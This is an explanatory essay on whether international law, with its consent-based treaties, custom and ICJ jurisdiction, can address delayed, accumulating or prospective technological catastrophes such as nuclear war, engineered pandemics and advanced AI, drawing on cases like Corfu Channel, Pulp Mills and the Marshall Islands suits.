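# International law and long-term catastrophic risks from technology

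## Catastrophic risk, delay and how international law is made

International law is the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with one another and, increasingly, in their treatment of people and the environment. Governments make these rules, and have mostly done so after something went wrong. This approach is poorly suited to technologies that could kill a large part of humanity, because some of the harm may arrive centuries after the act that causes it, and some may come from machines or organisms that nobody has built yet.

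*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* counts only a handful of studies on whether existing international law is fit for global catastrophic risks. In *Just About Time*, a review of two books on international law and time, Shlomo Agon and Saliternik (2024) find that international lawyers have left the core questions about time largely unexplored.

### Where the rules come from

The world has no parliament to make international law. Judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, take their list of sources from Article 38 of the Court's founding document, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945, Centre for International Law text). The ICJ (2019) said in a statement that the list dates back to the Court's predecessor in 1920. The three primary sources are treaties, custom and general principles of law. Judges also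 consult earlier judgments and scholars' writings, but only to help work out what the rules are.

A treaty is a written agreement binding on the states that join it. Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, treats treaties as a source of obligations for their parties rather than of rules for everyone, although the content of a treaty can later become customary law. A treaty against a dangerous technology therefore does not bind a state that declines to join, which may be the state that has the technology.

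A rule of customary international law binds all states except a "persistent objector", a state that has openly opposed the rule since it was forming, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The Commission, the UN's expert body for putting international law into written form, sets out the accepted test for such a rule in *Identification of customary international law* (2018). States must generally follow a practice and accept it as law, an attitude lawyers call *opinio juris*.

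General principles are the least precise of the three main sources of international law. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice still uses the 1920 phrase "recognized by civilized nations", which lawyers usually take to mean ideas that national legal systems share, such as good faith. General principles need neither a signature nor a long record of practice, so they appeal to writers who want law to cover new dangers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that precaution is already a general principle.

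Most of this structure rests on the consent of states. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Several governments relied on that statement when the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ found it unnecessary to rule on the point, because the nuclear-armed states that appeared did not dispute that they were bound by humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. But the court observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that a weapon is not illegal merely because no rule authorizes it. Anyone who claims that a legal limit exists must therefore identify the rule that imposes it.

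The same opinion shows how custom can fail to form. Opponents of nuclear weapons pointed out that no state had used one for half a century. Nuclear-armed states and some of their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to do so in self-defence, and that the occasion had not arisen. Because states disagreed about what the practice meant, the Court could not find the *opinio juris* that would have turned it into law. The General Assembly had passed resolutions against nuclear weapons since 1961, but these did not establish it either, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The judges thought a ban was perhaps forming, but that the continuing policy of deterrence held it back, so the states whose arsenals created the danger were also impeding a customary ban. Applying humanitarian law, the judges concluded that the use of nuclear weapons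 would generally be unlawful. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that they could reach no definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence.

### What a court can do when a state refuses

Consent also determines which cases the Court can hear. Under the Statute, only states may be parties to a case, and the Court has jurisdiction only where the states concerned have accepted it. States can accept jurisdiction by referring a particular dispute to the Court, by joining a treaty that provides for it, or by making a standing declaration that accepts it towards any other state that has made one. Seventy-five of the UN's 193 members had made such a declaration once Iceland did so in February 2026, according to *International Law in Brief* (2026), a bulletin of the American Society of International Law.

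If a state has never consented, the judges cannot hear the case, however grave the danger. If a state has consented but stays away, its opponent may still ask for judgment, and the judges may give it once they are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law. The judgment binds only the parties to that case. If the loser ignores it, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, has a veto.

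Advisory opinions avoid part of this difficulty. An authorised UN body asks the Court a legal question, and no single state can stop the answer by withholding consent. In 1996 the Court answered even though the United States, Britain and France, among others, had urged it not to. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and the judges themselves said that in giving one they state the law and cannot legislate.

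The Marshall Islands' cases on nuclear disarmament show how much these conditions matter. In April 2014 the government of the islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against nine countries for failing to negotiate disarmament. The Court could consider only those against India, Pakistan and Britain, as Scroll.in reported in *UN court dismisses Marshall Islands' nuclear disarmament case*. The other six countries had not accepted its jurisdiction. The Court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. In the British case the judges split eight to eight on this question and the President's casting vote decided it, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016). Under the majority's test, a dispute exists only if the accused state knew,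 or could not have failed to know, that the other side positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands' foreign minister had urged nuclear powers at the General Assembly in 2013 to intensify their efforts, but the majority read this as an appeal, not an accusation. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, his government did allege a breach of law, but in general terms and with Britain absent.

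In *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, Alvarez-Jimenez accuses the Court of bowing to the nuclear powers. President Abraham's own explanation was more modest. He said he had doubted the awareness test when his colleagues adopted it, but was now bound by five years of judgments. Vice-President Yusuf, dissenting, answered that those judgments did not support a test of awareness at all. Either way, the defect looks curable, since a plainly worded letter to London before filing would have met the test.

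A letter also gives a state warning, though, and the state can then change its consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Canada's declaration, as recorded in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, reserves the right to add or amend exceptions with effect from the moment of notice. In August 2023 Canada began to require six months' written warning before any state sues it. It could therefore use those six months to exclude a claim before the case is filed. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards the combined result as an effective withdrawal from the Court's jurisdiction.

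Human rights courts and committees are another forum besides the ICJ, and they can hear complaints from individuals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recommends this route partly because a tribunal with jurisdiction may be hard to find elsewhere. But these bodies also get their powers from treaties that states chose to join.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), published by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), lists hazards including deadly pandemics, volcanic gases and nuclear winter (the cold and famine that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun). An existential risk is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. The second part of that definition would be hard to write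 into a treaty because, unlike extinction, which has a biological meaning, it depends on a view of what humanity ought to become.

The same technology can threaten a global catastrophe without threatening human extinction. The ICJ wrote in 1996 that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem. Scientists who model nuclear winter describe deaths in the billions, but they mostly do not expect it to kill everyone. The legal difference is large because much of ordinary law assumes there will be survivors. A state that breaks a rule owes reparation to those it has injured, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The threat of having to pay is also a weaker deterrent for an actor that would perish along with its victims.

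Rules about weapons have tended to follow experience. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, seven years after a war in which armies had used it on a large scale. Extinction would leave no chance to learn in this way, so a rule can help prevent it only if the rule is in force, and obeyed, before the first failure. Lesser catastrophes leave room for correction, although one that destroyed governments and courts might leave very little.

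### Three ways in which time enters

Delayed harm appears long after the act that causes it. The standard example is radioactive waste, and another is nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands. Common Dreams (2016) quotes a Marshallese speaker as saying that the tests vaporized several islands and that, by some estimates, others will remain uninhabitable for thousands of years. This is an advocate's statement, not a survey, but the International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that radiation can damage the environment and the health of future generations. Such harm is difficult to address in law because the people injured have not been born when the act takes place. By the time they are alive, the government responsible may no longer exist and the evidence may be lost.

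The danger from a prospective technology does not exist yet. In 1925, nuclear weapons were such a technology. That year's ban on gas warfare extended to "analogous" materials and devices, and in a 1996 case at the International Court of Justice, some states argued that those words covered nuclear weapons. The court disagreed because the parties to the ban had never understood the words that way. A drafter writing for an unknown technology must choose between exact words that may miss it and broad words that governments can dispute. Customary law cannot help at this stage because it develops from state practice, and there is none yet. Waiting until the technology is clear is also risky because, as Shlomo Agon and Saliternik point out, faster change leaves less time to understand it, deliberate and intervene. Advanced AI presents this difficulty now, with part of the technology already in use.

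Accumulating risk is a small yearly chance of catastrophe that adds up to a large one over many years. Nuclear war is the clearest example. A year may pass without incident, and a government may sincerely consider that year's risk tolerable. But legal responsibility depends on a breach, meaning an act or omission by a particular state, and there are few occasions to identify one when a policy does not change. In the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, the judges said that an accusation about conduct that had not changed for many years needed to be especially specific.

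The arithmetic shows what a year-by-year view misses. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe in one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays constant and the years are independent, so that a safe year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

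1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts futures with several catastrophes more than once. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is about 9.5%.

| Yearly chance | Over 5 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Years until the odds are even |
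|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 6,900 |

If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a government that expects five years in office will probably leave before one happens, but a child born in its first year, with a normal lifespan, will more likely than not experience one.

The assumptions are questionable. Dangerous years cluster because one crisis can lead to another. Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war either, and this uncertainty changes the total risk. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance over a century is about 47%, not 63%, because catastrophe remains unlikely in the low-risk case. In 1996, the ICJ declined to quantify the risk that a nuclear exchange would escalate, and left states to bear that risk in mind.

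Despite these doubts, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant and above zero, however small, the total chance approaches certainty over a long enough period. If the yearly chance keeps falling, the total may never get close to certainty. For example, if the yearly chance begins at 1% and drops by a twentieth of its value each year, the total never passes about 18%, even over unlimited time. A treaty that only holds a danger steady therefore postpones the catastrophe on average without removing it, and the rules that would matter most over centuries are those that keep lowering the yearly chance.

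### The question

Today's states make international law by consent, mostly in response to past events. Can such law reduce the chance of technological catastrophes when the harm may come decades or centuries after the acts that cause it, or when the technology does not yet exist?

One view is that existing law is enough if states and courts apply it. Druzin and colleagues come close to this view on AI. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate against an existential threat, though they concede that no regulatory framework currently exists. This view requires a rule that binds the relevant states and a body that can enforce it.

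Another answer is that reformed international law would be enough. In her talk *The Public International Law Perspective on Evaluating Existential Risks*, Vöneky (2019), a professor of international law at Freiburg, finds usable tools in environmental law, the law of the sea, humanitarian law and human rights law. She also finds many gaps, but still thinks international law should be a basis for governing these risks. Reformers have to explain why states that stay outside the present rules would accept better ones.

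Finally, the obstacle may be political, in which case no legal reform would remove it. The best evidence for this view is that nuclear-armed states continued to rely on deterrence and mostly stayed outside the Court's jurisdiction. The evidence against it is that states, including nuclear powers, agreed to give up biological weapons altogether in the 1972 convention and chemical weapons in the 1993 convention.

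## In what senses international law is built around the present

Critics often call international law short-sighted. The complaint combines four separate claims:

- Courts judge conduct by the law in force when the conduct took place.
- Governments set international goals for short periods, often fifteen years.
- Governments make new law in reaction to crises that have already happened.
- Only states that exist now can consent to the law, and they make it for their own benefit.

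A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. It is largely true that courts apply the law of the time, but this does little harm. Waiting for a crisis before acting, as governments are said to do, would matter a great deal if no government survived the crisis to respond.

### Judging conduct by the law of its own time

A judge assesses an event under the law in force when it happened, not the law in force when the dispute arises or reaches a court. Lawyers call this the intertemporal rule, and the usual authority for it is Max Huber's 1928 award in the Island of Palmas arbitration, which Lubin cites in *Disruptive Technologies and the Need to Future Proof International Law*. Huber, a Swiss jurist, had to decide whether the island, between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies, belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. The American claim went back to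 Spain's discovery of the island in the sixteenth century. Similarly, a treaty does not bind its parties in relation to events that ended before it came into force, unless the parties intend otherwise.

Huber's rule matters for delayed harm. Verfassungsblog's *An Intertemporal Perspective on Intergenerational Equity* (2022) describes a thought experiment set in 2100, when scientists can trace a ruined environment to particular human activities, most of them from the early decades of this century. Governments create a High Commissioner for Intergenerational Relations. Under Huber's rule, the commissioner could condemn today's states only under rules that already bound them when they acted.

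The rule against retroactivity is mostly a matter of fairness, since nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet. It also gives governments a reason to legislate early, because a rule adopted after the decisive act cannot make that act unlawful.

Huber also distinguished acquiring a right from keeping it. Even if discovery had given Spain some title under sixteenth-century law, later law required a state to exercise authority over the territory to keep it. The Netherlands won because it had done so and Spain had not. By analogy, a state that lawfully built a dangerous installation decades ago might still have to follow today's law in running it. But Huber was dealing with territory, and critics objected that nobody's title is secure if it has to be earned again whenever the law changes.

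Human rights judges have also loosened the rule by treating the duty to investigate a death as separate from the death itself. This allowed the European Court of Human Rights, in *Šilih v. Slovenia*, to examine Slovenia's investigation of a death that occurred before the country joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Old treaties and new facts

Courts can also apply an old treaty to facts its drafters never imagined, a method called evolutionary interpretation. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether birching a boy on the Isle of Man was degrading punishment under a 1950 convention. The judges called the convention a "living instrument" and applied the standards of their own day.

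An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan river for purposes of *comercio*. Nicaragua argued that this meant trade in goods, as it had in 1858. In 2009, the International Court of Justice held that the word now also covers carrying tourists, reasoning that when states put a general term into a treaty with no end date, they presumably expect its meaning to develop.

The method also works for technology. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child predates public access to the internet, but in 2021 the committee that monitors the convention issued a comment applying it to the digital environment. Djeffal uses the comment to show how lawyers can bring old principles into the design of new products.

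So a treaty need not become obsolete when the technology changes, though the failed attempt to apply the 1925 gas ban to nuclear weapons showed that interpretation has limits. Interpretation also tends to come late. A judge needs a dispute and a committee needs a problem to comment on, and by then the technology has usually been in use for years. The comment on children's rights could still be useful decades after the internet arrived, but if a committee commented on an engineered pathogen only after its release, the pathogen might already have killed most people.

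### What counts as a long time

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a non-binding plan that UN members adopted in 2015, runs to 2030. So do the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and the environment. In a paper for the panel that Lubin chaired, Saliternik and Shlomo Agon treat these fifteen-year periods as evidence of a short time horizon. They accept that Sendai improved on its ten-year predecessor, which left out technological hazards, but they criticize the Goals for neglecting the most extreme threats, such as engineered pandemics.

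The fifteen-year deadline is weaker evidence of short-sightedness than it seems, because governments that care about the distant future may still set near deadlines. Voters and other governments can check a promise about 2030, unlike one about 2150, while many of the officials who made it are still in public life. Governments can also combine a long-term goal with short deadlines, as they did in the Paris Agreement of 2015, where they set a long-term limit on global warming and undertook to submit new national pledges every five years. The omission of engineered pandemics is better evidence of short-sightedness, since changing the deadline would not correct it.

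Two treaties of 1977 use similar terms for very different lengths of time. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) forbids its parties to attack one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, such as the weather, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded an understanding that "long-lasting" means a period of months, or approximately a season. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which regulates wars between states, forbids methods of warfare that are intended or can be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The Protocol does not define "long-term", but the negotiating records show that delegates had decades in mind, and some named twenty or thirty years as a minimum.

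The longer definition gives less protection. ENMOD requires only one of the three conditions, and a disruption of the climate lasting ten years would easily count as long-lasting. The Protocol requires all three, so if ten years is not "long-term", the prohibition does not apply, however severe the damage. In both treaties the period is a minimum, so contamination lasting ten thousand years meets both definitions. A treaty can therefore define "long" as one season and still cover harm in the distant future.

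### Law made after disasters

The claim that governments wait for crises has more support. Durkee's *Introduction* (2024) lists crises among the standard explanations of how international law changes. In a paper for the panel Durkee moderated, Shlomo Agon and Saliternik describe international law as usually reactive. Governments wrote the UN Charter in response to the Second World War, and they have negotiated most humanitarian law with the previous war in mind. Treaties and Security Council resolutions on terrorism have tended to follow particular attacks.

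Their most telling example is public health. Governments revised the International Health Regulations, the main treaty rules on the spread of disease, in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Those rules worked poorly against COVID-19, although experts had warned of such a pandemic. After COVID-19, World Health Organization members negotiated another treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it in May 2025.

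Making law in response to disasters has advantages, as the two scholars concede. Lawmakers know what problem they are solving, and governments can justify the burdens at home because the public has just seen the damage. But states sometimes act before the harm occurs. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, when the danger was still theoretical, and signed a climate convention in 1992, before most of the warming had occurred. No one has shown how common such cases are, and successful ones are easy to overlook because the disasters they prevent never happen.

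These exceptions do not remove the difficulty for extreme risks. States were able to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005 because SARS had killed fewer than a thousand people and left every government intact. Lawmaking that reacts to disasters can prepare for a catastrophe only if smaller, similar disasters happen first, and for some risks there may be none.

### Who consents and who benefits

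Only existing states can consent to a treaty, just as only living legislators can pass a statute. But a state is a legal person that outlives its governments, so one government's consent binds later ones until the state lawfully withdraws. The treaty's benefits need not be limited to people who were alive when the government signed.

The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Parents at the time were worried about fallout in their children's milk, and the negotiators wanted to end the contamination. But atmospheric tests also produce carbon-14, which takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a treaty made to protect people living in 1963 also protects people thousands of years later.

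The present generation's self-interest protects future generations only when the same act threatens both. Nuclear fallout threatened both, but a store of nuclear waste may not, if it starts leaking in five hundred years and the only effect today is the money saved on a cheaper container. The more the burdens of prevention fall on the present and the benefits on the future, the less future generations can rely on their ancestors' self-interest.

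### Short horizons and slow procedures

Short-sightedness and slowness are different faults in international law, though critics who allege the first often allege the second too. Governments responded very quickly to the explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor on 26 April 1986, but they acted only after the accident. By 26 September they had adopted a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force on 27 October. Climate law looks further ahead but has developed slowly. In 1992 governments undertook to protect the climate for present and future generations, but they took another 23 years to put a limit on warming into a treaty.

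Short horizons and slowness also have different remedies. For short horizons in national politics, González-Ricoy surveys "insulating devices", which give authority to independent bodies shielded from electoral pressure, and "constraining devices", which tie elected officials to rules they can't break without serious consequences. The usual proposals for slowness are easier treaty amendment, more power for technical committees, and informal agreements that need no ratification.

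These remedies can work against each other. A committee that can tighten a safety rule in a month can probably loosen it just as quickly, and a government under economic pressure may ask it to. A rule that is hard to change protects the future from such pressure, but it also preserves any mistake its drafters made. Reformers could make rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen, but that helps only if they know in advance which direction is safer. They may not know this for a vaccine technology that could also produce a weapon.

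### The argument for a longer view

Saliternik and Shlomo Agon (2024), in *Proactive International Law*, call for lawmaking that looks ahead as well as back. Their argument, which they also set out in the two panel papers, depends on five premises:

1. International rules and institutions mostly address problems of the present or recent past.
2. Technology now changes so quickly that past experience is a poor guide, and little time may remain once a danger is visible.
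3. The most serious of these dangers cross borders, so national law cannot contain them alone.
4. Early legal measures can still change what happens, and very high stakes can justify them even against unlikely dangers.
5. The interests of people who will live later deserve more weight than they now receive.

The conclusion is that states should plan decades and sometimes centuries ahead and act before the danger is certain. The premise about future people is deliberately modest. It corresponds to "weak" longtermism, the view that we should take long-run effects seriously, and does not require the stronger claim that those effects usually matter most, so a government could accept the premise and still spend most of its money on people alive today.

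The premise that early measures can change the outcome is easier to challenge. The two scholars admit that governments may act on wrong predictions, choose unsuitable rules, and restrict the freedom of the generations they mean to help. They answer that waiting is also risky. That is true, but it does not help a government choose among early rules. In some cases the best early measure may be a modest one, such as a duty to share information about accidents, because it remains useful even if the forecast is wrong.

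The two scholars' premise about speed is part of a broader theory. They distinguish three ideas of time in international law, which they call modern, postmodern and hypermodern.

The *modern* idea is that time runs in a straight line and law improves step by step as governments learn from experience. Histories of human rights usually follow this pattern, moving from the Universal Declaration of 1948 to binding treaties and then to courts and committees. But lawmakers who expect steady progress may underestimate new dangers.

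*Postmodern* writers reject the idea that time runs in a single line. They argue that old wrongs such as colonial rule continue to shape the present, so the law should not treat them as over. Climate treaties reflect some of this thinking when they assign different duties to rich and poor countries, partly because of past emissions. The two scholars find this approach valuable for justice but think it offers little guidance about future technology.

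The proposed alternative is the *hypermodern* idea, which centers on acceleration and draws on the French theorists Paul Virilio and Gilles Lipovetsky. Virilio argued that accidents used to be local, whereas modern technology makes a general catastrophe possible, such as a global nuclear war. On the hypermodern view, governments should forecast, act early and revise their rules as knowledge improves.

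The labels are useful for sorting attitudes, and the two scholars do not ask lawyers to choose only one. They find all three in the climate treaties. But the hypermodern idea contains a tension. If change is so fast that the past is a poor guide, forecasts built on past data will also be unreliable, and plans for centuries ahead will be the least reliable. Revising the rules often is a sensible response, but it is harder to combine with a promise that has to hold for centuries, such as keeping a waste site closed.

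### Why governments look at the near term

Saliternik and Shlomo Agon offer four causes of short time horizons: uncertainty, cognitive bias, self-interest and decentralised authority. It matters which cause is strongest, because better forecasts would help an uncertain government but would do little to change a selfish one.

*Uncertainty* is partly a good reason to wait. A state that accepts a limit on its freedom today wants to know what it gets in return, and nobody can say exactly what synthetic biology will look like in fifty years. Yet two of the scholars' examples suggest that uncertainty is not the main obstacle. By their account, negotiators at the World Trade Organization expected electronic commerce to become widespread and still wrote rules that did not fit it. Experts had also warned of a pandemic like COVID-19, and governments did not act on that forecast either.

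Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment, could explain why law tends to follow disasters. People judge an event more likely if they can easily recall or picture one like it (the availability bias). They also tend to prefer existing arrangements and to expect things to go well. The pattern could also be a rational response to evidence. A reactor accident shows that reactors can fail in that way, so a sensible official would raise the estimate of the risk after one.

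Another difficulty is that psychologists mostly study individuals, while states make treaties. In *Behavioral International Law* (2015), Broude considers this objection but still favours the behavioural approach over assuming that states and their officials are perfectly rational. An individual's bias affects a treaty most when a few people decide quickly. A ministry that consults several departments over some years might correct the bias, or everybody in it might share it.

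*Self-interest* is the simplest cause. Leaders want benefits that their supporters will notice, preferably before the next election. Autocrats do not face the same elections, but they also have to satisfy supporters and may worry more about the next year than the next century. If self-interest is the main cause, even a perfect forecast of long-term risks would change little.

*Decentralised authority* makes the other problems worse. No world government can make states contribute to prevention, so each state can hope that others will do it instead. States can still come together against an immediate danger, but they have less reason to settle their differences now when the danger is distant.

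### An experiment on self-interest

The claim about self-interest can be tested on people. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 *Nature* paper by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game for this purpose. Each "generation" is a group of five online players who share a pool of 100 units. Evonomics describes the participants as short-term workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

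Each of five players can take up to 20 units from a pool. If together they take 50 or fewer, the pool refills and the next group can play. If they take more, the pool stays empty and every later group gets nothing. A player who only wants money should take 20, because later groups cannot reward or punish the choice.

Split equally, the sustainable amount is 10 units per player. When players chose individually, they almost always destroyed the resource, mostly because a minority took far more than that. The rules make this easy, since future groups get nothing if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 11.

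The experimenters then let the players vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. This allowed three moderate players to overrule two greedy ones, and the groups consistently preserved the resource. According to Hauser and colleagues, voting worked partly because it restrained the greedy players and partly because it reassured people who would hold back only if others did too.

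Voting helped only if the result bound everyone. If three players bind themselves to taking 10 units each, the two outsiders can still take 40 between them, which brings the total to 70 and empties the pool.

Many people gave up money for strangers who could never repay them, which is encouraging. On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the experimenters left open whether this happened because voting made more people feel responsible for the future or because it only gave confidence to those who already did.

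The experiment is much weaker evidence about states. The players risked small sums of their own money, whereas a minister decides with other people's money and may lose office over it. Every player knew that 50 units was the limit, but nobody knows how many laboratories can work on dangerous pathogens before one of them causes a pandemic. The players also had equal power, unlike the Marshall Islands and the United States, and a large state that loses a vote may be able to ignore the result.

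The experiment also assumed a majority vote that binds the minority, which international law mostly lacks. A treaty resembles the partial agreement among three players, because the state most likely to take too much can decline to join. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but only if no permanent member uses its veto. Customary law is somewhat closer to the version that worked, since it binds every state except persistent objectors.

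## The duty to prevent foreseeable harm

Customary international law requires a state to use the means at its disposal to avoid significant harm to other states or to areas beyond national control, such as the high seas. Lawyers call this the duty of prevention and judge compliance by a standard of effort called due diligence. Because the rule is customary, a state cannot escape it by declining to sign a treaty. Its value against catastrophes depends on how much a government must know, and how close the harm must be, before the duty applies.

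### From a smelter to a general duty

The first case concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. Although a private company ran the smelter, an arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that Canada had to ensure that it did no further damage. The arbitrators said that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes when the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". That test suits damage that has already happened, because such evidence rarely exists for an accident that has not yet occurred.

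In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors. The judges did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but they concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, so it should have warned approaching ships. They refused, however, to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory merely because it controls that territory.

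The modern wording of the duty comes from *Pulp Mills*, a case Argentina brought over mills Uruguay had authorized on their shared river. In 2010 the ICJ held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that, to show due diligence, a state must assess the effects of any project that may do serious damage across a border before it approves the project. By then the rule covered risks that a state must examine in advance as well as damage proven afterwards.

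Uruguay lost on procedure because it had not properly informed Argentina before authorizing the mills, but the judges found no conclusive evidence that it had failed to prevent pollution. Similarly, in 2015, Costa Rica was found in breach for building a road beside the San Juan river without assessing the risk to Nicaragua, but Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. In practice, claimants have found it easier to show that a government failed to assess a danger than that it failed to control one.

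### Conduct and result

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, whereas an obligation of conduct requires a proper effort. The Paris Agreement contains both. Each party must prepare and communicate a national climate plan, and a party that produces no plan is in breach whatever its reasons. Each party must also use its best efforts to carry out its plan.

Prevention is an obligation of conduct, so a government that took proper care has not broken the law if an accident happens anyway. It is less clear whether a careless government has broken the law if no accident happens. In 2007, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If courts treated technological catastrophe the same way, they could find a breach only after a catastrophe had happened. The procedural duties avoid this problem because a state can breach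 them without causing any proven harm, as Costa Rica did.

In the 1872 *Alabama* arbitration, the United States claimed damages from Britain over a warship that a British yard had built for the Confederacy, and the two countries disagreed about how much care due diligence required. Britain said it meant the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs, while the United States said the care had to be in proportion to the stakes. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition and objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government today cannot use a gap in its statutes as an excuse for failing to control a new hazard.

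### What a state has to know and do

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contain the fullest statement of the duty. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023), but states have not turned them into a treaty. They still carry weight, and the International Court of Justice has quoted the Commission's commentary on them.

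Under the articles, a state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. But the test of foreseeability is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, so a government that underestimated or never noticed a danger can still be in breach. A state must also keep looking for hazardous activities on its territory. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New scientific findings can have the same effect if they reveal a weakness in a structure previously thought sound.

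The harm must be "significant", which the Commission defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The activity must be under the state's control, which usually means on its territory but also includes its ships at sea and land it occupies unlawfully. If a private firm runs the activity, the state's duty is to regulate the firm properly. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government admitted that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

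The Commission compares the care a state must take to that of "a good Government". States must take more care when the hazard is greater and when they are wealthier. The required care also changes as technology does, so safety rules that were adequate thirty years ago may not be adequate now.

### Small chances of disaster

Article 2 is the most important provision for catastrophic risks. It defines the risks that trigger the duty as including "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. The Commission explains that the threshold is the combined effect of probability and magnitude, so a small chance of minor damage does not trigger the duty.

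The International Law Commission does not say how to combine the probability of harm with its severity, but one method is to multiply them. A laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 50 million people would cause 5,000 deaths on average, far more than many factories cause by polluting every day. A government that considered only the most likely outcome would treat the laboratory as harmless.

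A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to eight deaths on average, but the articles leave open whether that chance is too small to count. The Commission said it wanted to avoid imposing obligations on virtually every activity. Foreseeability provides some limit, because a properly informed observer must have some reason to take the danger seriously.

The articles also apply only to harm that follows from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added these words mainly to exclude monetary and social policy, but it used weapons as an example. The articles cover the risk that stored weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that somebody will decide to fire them, because war is not a physical consequence of storage. The low-probability clause therefore covers an accident in a nuclear arsenal but not the larger danger of nuclear war.

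Even where the articles apply, they seldom forbid anything. The state must require prior authorization for the activity, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. Those states can ask for consultations to seek a fair balance between the danger and the activity's benefits. If the talks fail, the state may still let the activity go ahead, provided it takes the others' interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to its national security. These terms suit a chemical plant near a border, where a neighbour can negotiate for filters or a different site, better than a risk to everyone, where nearly two hundred governments would be entitled to consultation without having a veto.

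One factor in that balance is whether the harm can be repaired. In a draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) preferred prevention for a related reason, because compensation often cannot restore what existed before. If the risk is extinction, a government weighing the factors honestly would have to give the possibility of repair no value.

### The climate opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, for other states and for present and future generations. It also asked what legal consequences states face if they have caused significant harm. The court answered on 23 July 2025 in an opinion reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

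The judges concluded that the duty of prevention covers a global process to which every country contributes. Some governments had argued that it covers only direct harm across a border, such as the smelter's fumes. But the court had already said in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that the duty protects areas beyond national control. The judges added that it can apply when many acts together cause the harm, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share.

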